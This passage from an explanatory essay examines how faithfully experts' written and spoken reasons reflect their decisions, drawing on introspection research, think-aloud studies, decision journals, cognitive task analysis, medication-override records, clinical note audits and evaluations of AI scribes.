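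Morris and colleagues then worked out the weights by fitting several decision methods, and combinations of them, to each person's choices. Older studies had assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40% of these participants seemed to do so. The rest took shortcuts. Some based their choices on a single attribute, some counted every attribute they cared about equally, and some noted only which option was better on an attribute, not by how much. Someone who honestly reports caring only about size looks confused to a researcher who assumes graded weights for all nine attributes, so the older studies probably made people seem less aware than they were.

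The correlation between each person's nine stated weights and nine fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without the people who did this in any of the three studies, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Of those choosing homes, 35% and 36% correctly identified their whole method, as did 47% of those choosing films. Random guessing would have been right one time in six. The comparison with the weights isn't quite fair, because a correlation can be high when answers are only nearly right, while this measure counts only exact answers. Still, it suggests trusting a person's list of what mattered somewhat more than their account of the rule, though the rule is what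 a developer most wants a model to learn.

The remaining two studies tested Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that outsiders would do as well. Each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and earned a bonus for naming that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the deciders' averages. Deciders were also more likely to name the whole method correctly, though they earned no bonus for accuracy.

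The gap doesn't prove that people observe their own decision-making. They might know from past experience that they hate small homes, and infer from that how much weight they gave to size. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out. If a recorded reason is right, it makes little difference how the writer came to know it.

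The results would have surprised most people in the field. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior academics were the most pessimistic at 0.32. But the experts' average guess for the share of people who would name their whole method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

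Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread may be error, because a correlation over nine attributes is a noisy measure. Accuracy also depended on which method a person had used, how well the models fitted the choices and how well the person understood the questions, but together these explained no more than about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured, including scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate, so an employer could not use such questionnaires to identify staff who know their own reasons.

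The findings about the stockings and the rented homes conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that everyone could see in the table and would accept as reasons. They did not ask whether an attribute's position in the table had any effect, which would have been closer to the question about the stockings. People may be good at saying which of the obvious considerations influenced their choice and still miss an influence that nobody would think to list.

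### From rented homes to expert work

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most real choices don't come with their attributes set out in a table, and that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it is less explicit. A claims handler, for example, has to find the cues in letters and photographs. Experts also tend to leave out steps when they describe a procedure, so they may never mention a cue they use without noticing.

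Professional training makes self-reports harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson discussed studies of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers rating shares, in which researchers compared the weights experts said they gave each factor with the weights fitted to their decisions. A 1971 review had found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck by the partial agreement that almost all of the studies found, which was rare in the evidence they had gathered. They attributed it to training, since psychologists and brokers learn which signs should count and could probably have stated reasonable weights before seeing any cases.

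One proposed check is to ask a broker what weights a neighbouring broker uses. If that answer predicts her own decisions as well as the weights she reports for herself, her account of her own weights has added nothing. In a similar test, people choosing homes and films predicted their own choices better than observers did. A claims handler would find the test harder to pass, because everyone in the office learns from the company's rules what counts as a good reason. However, the older studies of professionals may have underestimated what the brokers knew, because researchers then assumed that everyone adds up all the cues.

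Timing and motives differ as well. Participants answered within minutes of making 100 similar choices and had no obvious reason to hide a preference for large kitchens. Nisbett and Wilson expected accounts to become more stereotyped as time passed and the details faded, which is a problem for a handler who writes up last month's claims. A handler who pays small claims to avoid paperwork also has a reason to hide that motive. Morris and colleagues raise a similar worry about choices that involve other people, where someone may not want to know about a bias or admit to it.

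The biggest difference may be in what people had to report. In these studies, they rated nine listed attributes and described their general approach to a hundred choices. The handler has to explain, in a sentence or two of free text, why she paid one particular claim, and she could be wrong about that claim even if her general account is accurate. Morris and colleagues did ask participants, before showing them any rating scales, to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but did not analyse those answers in the paper.

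## Ways of drawing reasons out of experts, and when to ask

A claims handler can explain a payment while she is still reading the file, shortly after she decides, or months later when an interviewer asks how she deals with late claims. Memory fades over that time, which is a reason to ask early. But an expert busy with a task can't say much about it, and some of what she knows comes out only when somebody questions her afterwards.

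### While the expert is working

In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task, and a researcher records and transcribes it. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the classic case for trusting such transcripts, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists should treat what people say as data, like reaction times or eye movements. Using people's words this way requires a theory of how people produce them, just as using a balance requires at least a rudimentary theory of how it works.

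Their theory is that people can report what they are paying attention to. This information is held in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items at a time. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and people can sometimes recall it later. People can only guess when asked about something they never attended to, because it is in neither memory.

Most adults who add 3 and 4 retrieve the answer from memory and have nothing more to report. To multiply 17 by 45, they need intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 × 45, which they hold in mind long enough to say aloud. Practice makes hard tasks more like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which then runs much faster but no longer exposes its intermediate steps. The experts whose reasons are most worth having are therefore likely to have the fewest steps to report.

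The theory implies several conditions for trusting a report:

- The person should speak during the task or immediately after it.
- The question should be about one particular case. Someone who has handled fifty similar cases and has to say how she generally does it may fall back on how people ought to do it.
- The question should not suggest an answer. "Did you check the date?" invites a yes from a handler who remembers nothing about it. If she mentions the date unprompted, that is much better evidence.
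- The person should report her thoughts and not explain them. To explain, she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which may change how she does the task.

The last condition is a problem for a company that wants reasons, because think-aloud works best when nobody asks for any. Ericsson and Simon warned that people's motives and reasons often "may not be available directly or even at all". The company gets a sequence of thoughts, and somebody else has to work out from it why the handler paid.

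Ericsson and Simon used these conditions to answer Nisbett and Wilson, who had argued that people often infer their reasons instead of observing them. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that in many of the experiments behind that argument, researchers had asked questions that participants could not answer from memory. Some asked participants why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, and others asked how people would have reacted to a different version of the experiment. Most also waited too long to ask.

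They also cited experiments in which people's words matched their actions almost perfectly. In one, people sorting cards by a rule said where they would put each card, then put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons for where they had placed a card, and the reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These results are less impressive than they look, because people sort cards by a rule about as consciously as they do anything, and a person who made up a reason after placing a card would also make up one that fitted.

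#### Whether talking changes the work

If thinking aloud changed people's decisions, the transcript would not show how they normally make them. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down slightly but leave the course of their thinking unchanged. The evidence mostly supports this prediction. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1989 study that found an effect, but also a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues that found no evidence of one.

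They then ran a larger test of their own, recruiting 700 Americans online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers into 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each person had ten puzzles and up to three minutes for each. Of the 700, 640 thought aloud and the other 60 worked without any instruction to talk. On the same puzzles, the talkers were right 49% of the time and the others 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The talkers also took longer per puzzle, 125 seconds against 118. Both groups found much the same puzzles hard, which suggests that talking had not changed how people approached them. With only 60 people in the comparison group, though, a small loss of accuracy remains quite possible.

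The study mainly aimed to make think-aloud less laborious. The method has gone out of fashion in cognitive science because someone has to transcribe each recording and then code it, sorting what the person said into steps that researchers can compare. The classic studies often had only one participant or a handful. Wurgaft and colleagues used speech recognition for the transcripts and a language model for the coding. The model turned each transcript into a diagram of the player's search, with a point for each set of numbers still available and a line for each operation the player tried. A program checked the diagrams for impossible steps and sent faulty ones back for correction, up to five times.

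Two of the researchers coded 50 recordings by hand for comparison. Each recording lasted at most three minutes but took about ten minutes to code, so the set took each researcher more than eight hours on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. The language model took less than two hours and cost $74. All seven models the team tried agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, although the best came fairly close.

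Automatic coding doesn't help when people say nothing useful. The software reminded players to speak whenever they had been too quiet for 20 seconds, yet 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, almost a fifth, contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. The Game of 24 also suits automatic coding unusually well because every possible move is an arithmetic operation, while an insurance claim has no such list of moves. The diagrams also show which operations a player tried but little about why.

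People also tend to stop talking when a task gets hard, which is often when a listener most wants to hear from them. In an emergency, asking them to keep talking could do harm. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) suggests that staff who revive newborn babies should think aloud only in simulations. After a real emergency, they could watch a recording from eye-tracking glasses to help them remember.

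Despite these gaps, a transcript keeps the signs of trouble that people usually leave out of a written note. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 AI models. When people were getting a problem wrong, their talk became less coherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong. A model trained only on tidy notes gets few examples of an expert noticing that something has gone wrong.

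### Before anyone knows the result

A decision journal asks much less of the expert. She writes a dated note of the decision, her reasons and what she expects to happen, and does so before the result is known. For the late claim, it might read:

> 3 March. I paid £1,800 on a claim filed 14 days late. The customer was in hospital for most of the filing period. I expect no sign of fraud within a year (80% sure). I would change my mind if the hospital could not confirm the dates.

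This takes a minute or two. The note is as selective as any other free-text reason, and it leaves out the hesitation that a transcript would record. Its advantage over a note written later is that the handler doesn't yet know the outcome.

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects people's memories of their own opinions. In the 1970s, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes of the trips were. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to outcomes they believed had not.

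Reasons can be distorted in the same way. Suppose the hospital tells the insurer in October that it never treated this customer. The handler may then remember that the letter looked odd to her. If the hospital instead confirms the dates, she may remember having no doubts. She can be sincere either way, and nobody can check her memory. Knowing the result also affects how people judge whether a decision was sound, so a supervisor may decide that the handler was careless even though her decision was sensible given the evidence she had.

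The dated entry preserves what the handler wrote in March, provided that she can't edit it later, but it can't show that she paid the claim because of the hospital stay. A journal entry is written before the result is known but often after the decision, and by then she may already be defending her choice. If she paid because the claim was under her limit, the entry records the wrong reason.

The expected result also makes it possible to check whether the expert is right as often as she thinks. This takes more entries than people might imagine. Suppose she writes "80% sure" in ten entries and is right in six. This is only weak evidence that she is overconfident, because someone who is right 80% of the time would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance. If she were right in 30 of 50 entries, the evidence would be much stronger, because such a person would get 30 or fewer right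 only about once in a thousand times. Many decisions at work also never produce a result to check against. For example, an insurer that pays a claim often never learns whether it should have.

There is little controlled evidence that keeping a decision journal improves decisions or yields more faithful reasons. The case for journals rests mainly on research on hindsight and on recommendations from people who keep one.

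In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's case history and three possible diagnoses. They told some of the neuropsychologists which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probability they would have given it without knowing. Hindsight bias was smaller among those who first had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right. This supports recording the reasons against a decision as well as those for it. The entry above gives reasons against its decision only in the last sentence. But the neuropsychologists wrote their reasons in a single session, so the experiment didn't test notes that people keep for months.

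Forecasting tournaments produce records closer to a journal. Participants give dated probabilities for events such as elections and wars, often with written reasons, and the organisers later score the probabilities against what happened. A team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had run one of the largest tournaments, used software to compare the reasons written by forecasters of different ability. The best forecasters more often referred to similar past cases and weighed conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork made forecasters more accurate and also made their written reasons more like those of the best forecasters.

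So a forecaster's written reasons are evidence about the forecaster's skill, but writing them may not have contributed to it. Good forecasters might write better notes anyway, and training could improve the forecasts and the notes separately. To test whether writing helps, organisers would have to ask a random half of the forecasters for reasons with their numbers and the other half for numbers alone. Even that test would not show whether the reasons people write are the ones that led to their forecasts.

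### Asking afterwards

Cognitive task analysis is based on the assumption that experts will leave things out unless someone presses them. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, describe how it works for an operation. Researchers watch the procedure, then interview several surgeons about the order of the steps, the decisions they have to make and their reasons for them, and common mistakes and how to correct them. The surgeons then usually work towards an agreed version.

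Zehnder and colleagues report more than a hundred varieties of cognitive task analysis. In a common one, the critical decision method, the expert recalls one unusual incident and answers questions about the judgements she made during it. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that asking about a specific event makes her answers more reliable, but that pointed questions and the delay between the incident and the interview make them less so.

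All this is slow. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance for people who design assessments of surgeons, allows three to six months for the analysis, typically with more than 15 experts. The analysis also produces a different kind of record from a transcript or a journal. At an insurer, it might describe how handlers compare the date of the hospital letter with the filing deadline and call the hospital if the two don't fit. That would help train a new handler, or a model, but it would not explain why one handler paid one claim on day 74. Where experts disagree, seeking an agreed version may also hide the disagreement.

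The interviews can turn up knowledge that nobody has written down. In a 1993 study that Zehnder and colleagues describe, researchers used the critical decision method with nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. The nurses described the cues they had used to recognise early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 36% of those cues appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. The nurses called one of these cues "sick eyes". Instructors later added the missing cues to textbooks.

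It is harder to say how much of this needed special questioning. The education researcher David Feldon wrote in a review that the interviewers had pressed the nurses for specifics from the start. He withdrew that description in an *Erratum* (2007), because nobody in the first interviews had told the nurses what kind of detail to give. A request to be specific might therefore have brought out some of what the later questions did, just as easily.

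### The claim that experts leave out 70%

People who recommend cognitive task analysis often cite an estimate of how much experts leave out when they describe a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, the description of a course on the method, write that experts omit about 70% of their decisions. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023), in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, write that when clinicians teach, they remember roughly 30% of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them. Neither figure comes with the number of experts tested or the tasks they were tested on.

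The studies behind it are small. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a structured interview. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck to let a patient breathe. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. Outside medicine, Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied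 how people with different levels of research experience designed experiments and interpreted the results.

| Study | Task | Who described it | What they left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and colleagues | Inserting a shunt in the thigh | At most nine surgeons, without a structured interview | Nearly 70% of decision steps |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Opening an airway in the neck | Three surgeons, while teaching | 73% of decision steps, 51% of action steps |
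| Feldon | Designing experiments and evaluating results | Researchers from novice to expert | At least 48% of all steps |

The 73% figure is imprecise because the list for the neck procedure had only five decision steps and only three surgeons were tested against it. They left out an average of 3.6 steps each, or about 11 omissions out of a possible 15. One fewer omission would have lowered the figure to 67%.

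The figure is also older than both studies of surgeons. Zehnder and colleagues repeat it and cite a 2006 book chapter by Elen and Clark. Later writers attribute omission rates of 48% to 88% to another chapter from that year, Feldon and Clark's *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis as a method*. Clark co-wrote both chapters and both surgical studies, so they hardly count as independent confirmation.

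The surgeons also may not have forgotten everything they left out. A teacher can skip a step because the students already know it. And since the 46 steps came from other surgeons, a teacher who does the procedure slightly differently would seem to have omitted something. It is reasonable to conclude that experts' unaided descriptions have large gaps, particularly where they have to make a decision, but there is no good basis for applying the 70% figure to claims handlers or investors.

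Structured questioning filled some of the gaps. When the same three surgeons were interviewed about the neck procedure, they named an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%) before the interviewer began prompting them and 31 (66%) afterwards. Zehnder and colleagues report this as 22% more steps, but the gain was 22 percentage points, which is over 50% more steps. The surgeons still missed a third of the list. No comparison group had a second try without the prompts, so some of the gain may have come from having longer to think.

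In the shunt study, the structured interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided ones. This figure comes from a single surgeon, who may just have been good at explaining things. It is separate from the nearly 70% of decisions that the other surgeons omitted.

A better test of what the interviews add is whether people learn more from them. Edwards and colleagues combined four randomised trials and found that surgical trainees whose lessons drew on cognitive task analysis knew procedures considerably better, by 1.36 standard deviations, than those given conventional lessons. Two trials with medical students found no advantage in performing a procedure, perhaps because the students knew too little surgery to use the extra detail. But Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies had not separated the source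 of the lessons' content from the way designers had organised it. The trainees may have done better because their lessons were laid out more clearly.

Experts also describe their own work inaccurately, and an interviewer looking for gaps may not notice. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, compared researchers' explanations with what they did as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. The explanations were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent where the work involved more abstract thinking, such as sizing up a situation or building a mental model of it. Employers and AI developers would most like experts to explain this kind of thinking.

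## What clinical records show about reasons written on the job

The surgeons and researchers in those studies were explaining their work to people who had come to study it, but most recorded reasons come from someone with a form to finish and another case waiting. Medicine is the best place to see what people write under those conditions, because hospitals ask for reasons on a huge scale and the answers can often be checked against other records. A patient's chart shows whether a doctor ordered the blood test she promised, and in several studies a camera or microphone recorded what doctors said and did.

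### Reasons for dismissing a warning

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may show a warning that the patient is allergic to it or already takes another drug that interacts with it. If she prescribes it anyway, which is called an override, the software often prompts her to enter a reason.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two and a half years of records from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Doctors there overrode 4.2 million medication warnings, or 95.2% of those they received. They had to choose an entry from a drop-down list each time, but for 37.7% of overrides they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". The most common choice, at 43.4%, was "Physician Approved Override".

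Apart from "Other", the options recorded only that someone had approved the order, looked at the warning or used clinical judgement. None was a clinical reason, so a doctor who wanted to give one had to type it. Staff typed something for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of these entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the others were little more informative, such as "DR DECISOON", although one person explained that a patient was struggling with prescriptions that ran out at different times. Only about one override in a thousand had a typed entry containing real words.

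The decisions were mostly better than the reasons recorded for them. Two pharmacists compared 307 overrides with the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of warning, although four-fifths of all warnings concerned duplicate drugs. The pharmacists judged 32 of the 37 duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 overrides of warnings about a newly recorded allergy.

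Many of the warnings were pointless. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. On the wards, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 medicines ordered. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 warnings about medicines whose warnings doctors often dismissed, and found only 7.3% clinically relevant. Doctors understandably didn't write careful reasons for ignoring false alarms, but the same list and habits applied to allergy warnings, where a real reason would have been useful.

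In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied a better warning system at 36 American primary care practices. The staff who ran it had already removed many false alarms, and its list offered clinical reasons for overriding a warning. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, for a total of 496, so the results don't describe a typical prescriber. Prescribers who chose "Other" were supposed to explain in their own words. They chose it alone 98 times and gave an explanation 18 times (3.6% of all overrides).

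The researchers then looked in the charts for evidence of what the prescribers had claimed.

| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the charts showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) did the monitoring |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) adjusted the dose or monitored as needed |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | In 63 (81%), the patient had been on the newer drug long enough to tell |
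| Other, with no explanation | 80 | In 70 (88%), the notes contained a possible reason |

A doctor who chose "will monitor" and then didn't may have meant to and forgotten, or may have picked that reason to get past the warning. The chart doesn't show which. A model trained on these records would learn to justify risky drug combinations by promising tests, though most of the tests promised in the records were never done. The claim that a patient had tolerated both drugs was accurate more often, perhaps because it was about the past and the doctor could already know whether it was true.

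A doctor who left the box blank may still have had a reason for the override. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. But the pharmacist who read the charts was looking for anything that could have supported the override, and the doctor may have had a different reason or none.

Slight and colleagues judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. None of the 158 came from the "already tolerated" or blank "Other" groups, because the researchers sent those overrides straight to chart review. The stated reason therefore partly determined the verdict, and prescribers who chose "Other" and typed nothing avoided a rating of inappropriate. Using such verdicts to test whether good reasons go with good decisions would partly compare the reasons with themselves.

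Other hospitals' records look similar. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors' most common reasons for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending largely on the type of warning.

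### What people said and what reached the notes

Doctors have more room to explain themselves in their notes. A typical note ends with an "assessment and plan", where the doctor writes what she thinks is wrong and what she intends to do about it. Most of the reasons should be in this section.

On a surgical ward round, a senior surgeon makes decisions at the bedside and usually a very junior doctor writes them down. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 of these bedside visits at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes. They classed a point as major if leaving it out could harm the patient or delay their discharge, and as minor if it was relevant but leaving it out would do little or no harm. Their example of a minor point was a surgeon talking through how he reached a decision.

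| | Major points (1,230) | Minor points (545) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded correctly | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| Recorded wrongly | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Left out | 28.3% | 40.6% |

Minor points were more likely to go missing but hardly more likely to be wrong. The 55.0% also covers minor matters other than reasons, and the researchers did not count spoken reasoning separately, so it can't be read as a success rate for reasons. A panel that included surgeons, junior doctors and members of the public agreed on the definition of a minor point, and they treated the explanation as something the patient could do without. That may be right for the patient's care, but a company that wants to train a model on the notes would consider the explanation much more important.

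Leaving out the reason for a decision can also make it harder to catch a mistake in how the decision was recorded. One surgeon said that a urinary drain should come out because every line into the body is a possible source of infection, but the junior doctor wrote that the catheter and drain were to stay in. If the junior doctor had also written down the worry about infection, the next reader would probably have noticed that it didn't fit the recorded decision.

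Individual junior doctors correctly recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the major points, and those with more experience did no better. A ward's notes could therefore contain many of the reasons or few of them, depending on which doctor wrote them.

Doctors who write their own notes also leave things out. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at clinics for American veterans. Four of the notes had no assessment and plan, and 19 had nothing on how severe the patient's conditions were or how they were changing. Notes were more likely to leave out issues raised by the patient than issues raised by the clinician. When clinicians raised a social or psychological issue, 92% of notes fully covered it, compared with 45% when patients did. For medical issues, the figures were 49%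 and 31%. Some of the cues behind a decision may therefore be missing from the notes because the patient, rather than the clinician, raised them.

Nearly half of these notes also contained something that the reviewers expected to find in the recording but couldn't. The reviewers still rated the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.2 for organisation.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, found even more unsupported content in emergency departments. Observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits while microphones recorded the conversations. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers checked two parts of each note: the questions about symptoms in each part of the body, and the physical examination.

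Berdahl and colleagues found that the recordings supported only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the doctors had documented, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems that the doctors claimed to have examined. For the first figure, the researchers took the stock phrase that all other systems were negative to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 groups. Ignoring the phrase raises the figure to 54.2%. The researchers point to American rules that have tied payment to documentation since the 1990s, and to software that fills in standard text.

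The unsupported entries were mostly for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations in the notes had no support, compared with only 3 of the 55 examinations of the abdomen or genital area. This is somewhat reassuring, since a doctor's reason for treating stomach pain is more likely to rest on the abdomen than on the ears. But the unsupported entries could still mislead a researcher who uses notes to estimate how much weight doctors gave each cue, because the ears would appear in the data as something the doctor had checked and taken into account.

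Comparing a note with a recording tests facts better than it tests reasons. Treloar and colleagues could show that a surgeon gave a reason aloud that was missing from the note, but not that it was his real reason, since doctors may well explain a decision to a patient differently from how they reached it. A reason that appears in the note but not in the recording may still be true.

Berdahl and colleagues did not test reasons, but a false fact in a note can still rule one out. If a note gives clear lungs as the reason for not ordering an X-ray, but the doctor never listened to the chest, clear lungs can't be why she decided against it. A true fact doesn't confirm the reason, since she may have listened, heard nothing unusual and skipped the X-ray because the queue was long.

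### A required reason that matched the notes

The most encouraging results come from a much simpler requirement. From May 2022, clinicians at 12 walk-in clinics in Tennessee had to choose an indication, the condition a drug is meant to treat, whenever they ordered an antibiotic electronically. Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders*, compared the choice with the diagnosis in the clinician's note for 644 prescriptions and found that the two matched in 613 (95.2%). The diagnosis codes attached to the visits matched the notes less often, 83.3% of the time the summer before the requirement and 87.7% afterwards, even though the researchers accepted a match with any one of a visit's codes.

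The clinics had several advantages over the hospitals in Riyadh. Their list consisted of actual conditions, chosen from the diagnoses that clinicians most often gave when they prescribed antibiotics. The clinician had usually just made the diagnosis, so giving the reason took one click. Nearly a third of the visits were for strep throat. The reason was easy to check because the diagnosis was in the same patient's record. And the clinician wasn't defending herself against a warning that was probably a false alarm.

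An insurer could do the same by replacing the code "exceptional circumstances" with codes for specific excuses, such as a hospital stay, which an auditor could check against the letter in the file.

The match was weaker where the list fitted the work badly. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic to prevent an infection, the reason they chose from the list matched their note only 57% of the time. Oertli and colleagues suggest that someone treating a dog bite may have chosen "skin infection" as the nearest option. Bronchitis was the other exception, matching 88.9% of the time, slightly below the 92.3% for diagnosis codes the year before. The list described antibiotics as typically not indicated for bronchitis, and the researchers think this may have discouraged clinicians from choosing it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if the researchers are right, some clinicians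 wrote "bronchitis" in the note and gave the software a more acceptable reason for the same prescription.

A match with the chart does not prove that the diagnosis caused the prescription, because the same clinician enters both diagnoses, probably within minutes. If she prescribes an antibiotic because a parent insists on one, then enters "sinusitis" in both the order and the note, the study would count this as a success. It measured whether clinicians were consistent, which rules out random clicking but not a false reason given twice. Some clinicians were more candid, since the researchers' list of uncommon diagnoses in the notes includes "patient request".

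Even a true indication explains only part of the decision. Strep throat is a reason to prescribe an antibiotic, but not to choose one antibiotic over another. After the change, 32% of prescriptions still differed from what the clinics' own guidelines recommended for the diagnosis, down from 37% the year before. Oertli and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to accountable justification, the effect of having to give a reason that colleagues can see.

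### Software that drafts the note

AI scribes record a visit and draft the note, which the clinician edits and signs. Because a scribe records everything said, it should lose fewer spoken reasons than a junior doctor trying to keep up on a ward round, but it can't record a reason that nobody says aloud.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, give some idea of how much this leaves out. Several of them work for Abridge, a company that sells scribe software, and they analysed clinicians' edits to the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the software's input supports. A clinician might add a test result, something a colleague told her, or her own judgement. These edits may be correct, but a model trained to reproduce them from the recording alone may learn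 to make things up.

#### Measured quality

The drafts score well on the usual measures. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Gold Coast Hospital in Australia that compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a doctor and one by a scribe, from the same appointments. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the doctors' 34.6. The scribe did better on organisation and thoroughness and slightly worse on accuracy. One clinician, who belonged to the project team, gave all the scores.

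At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe rated 356 of its drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Both trials took place in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these error rates are probably out of date.

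Neither trial scored the assessment and plan separately, so a draft could score well for a full and tidy account of the symptoms even if it explained the doctor's thinking poorly. Weiner and colleagues used nearly the same scale, and notes with a lot of unverifiable content scored well on it.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI-drafted notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but lower in quality for children. Doctors also typed more of the note themselves when they used AI, but the review does not report how much of that typing was reasoning.

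#### What clinicians add

In the Gold Coast trial, a scribe's draft recorded a decision but not the doctor's reasons for it. The draft plan was to repeat a patient's stool test before surgery to reverse an ileostomy, an opening that surgeons make from the bowel through the abdomen. The clinician kept this plan and added the reasons: the symptoms were somewhat ambiguous, the patient needed surgery and the patient was anxious. The clinician also added when it would be safe not to give preventive treatment for the infection. Another doctor in the trial said, "I don't necessarily say everything".

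In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported similar complaints from 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Specialists in particular said the drafts were generic and lacked the reasoning that weighs one possible diagnosis against another. Several clinicians also said that when they mentioned something as a possibility, the software made it sound definite.

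The edits themselves give weaker support for the complaint about certainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits and found that only 4.1% changed how certain a statement was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". A larger study, *Examine Clinicians’ Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used a list of hedging words to compare 62,811 sections of drafts and final notes. Where clinicians rewrote a sentence, they introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it completely in 3,135.

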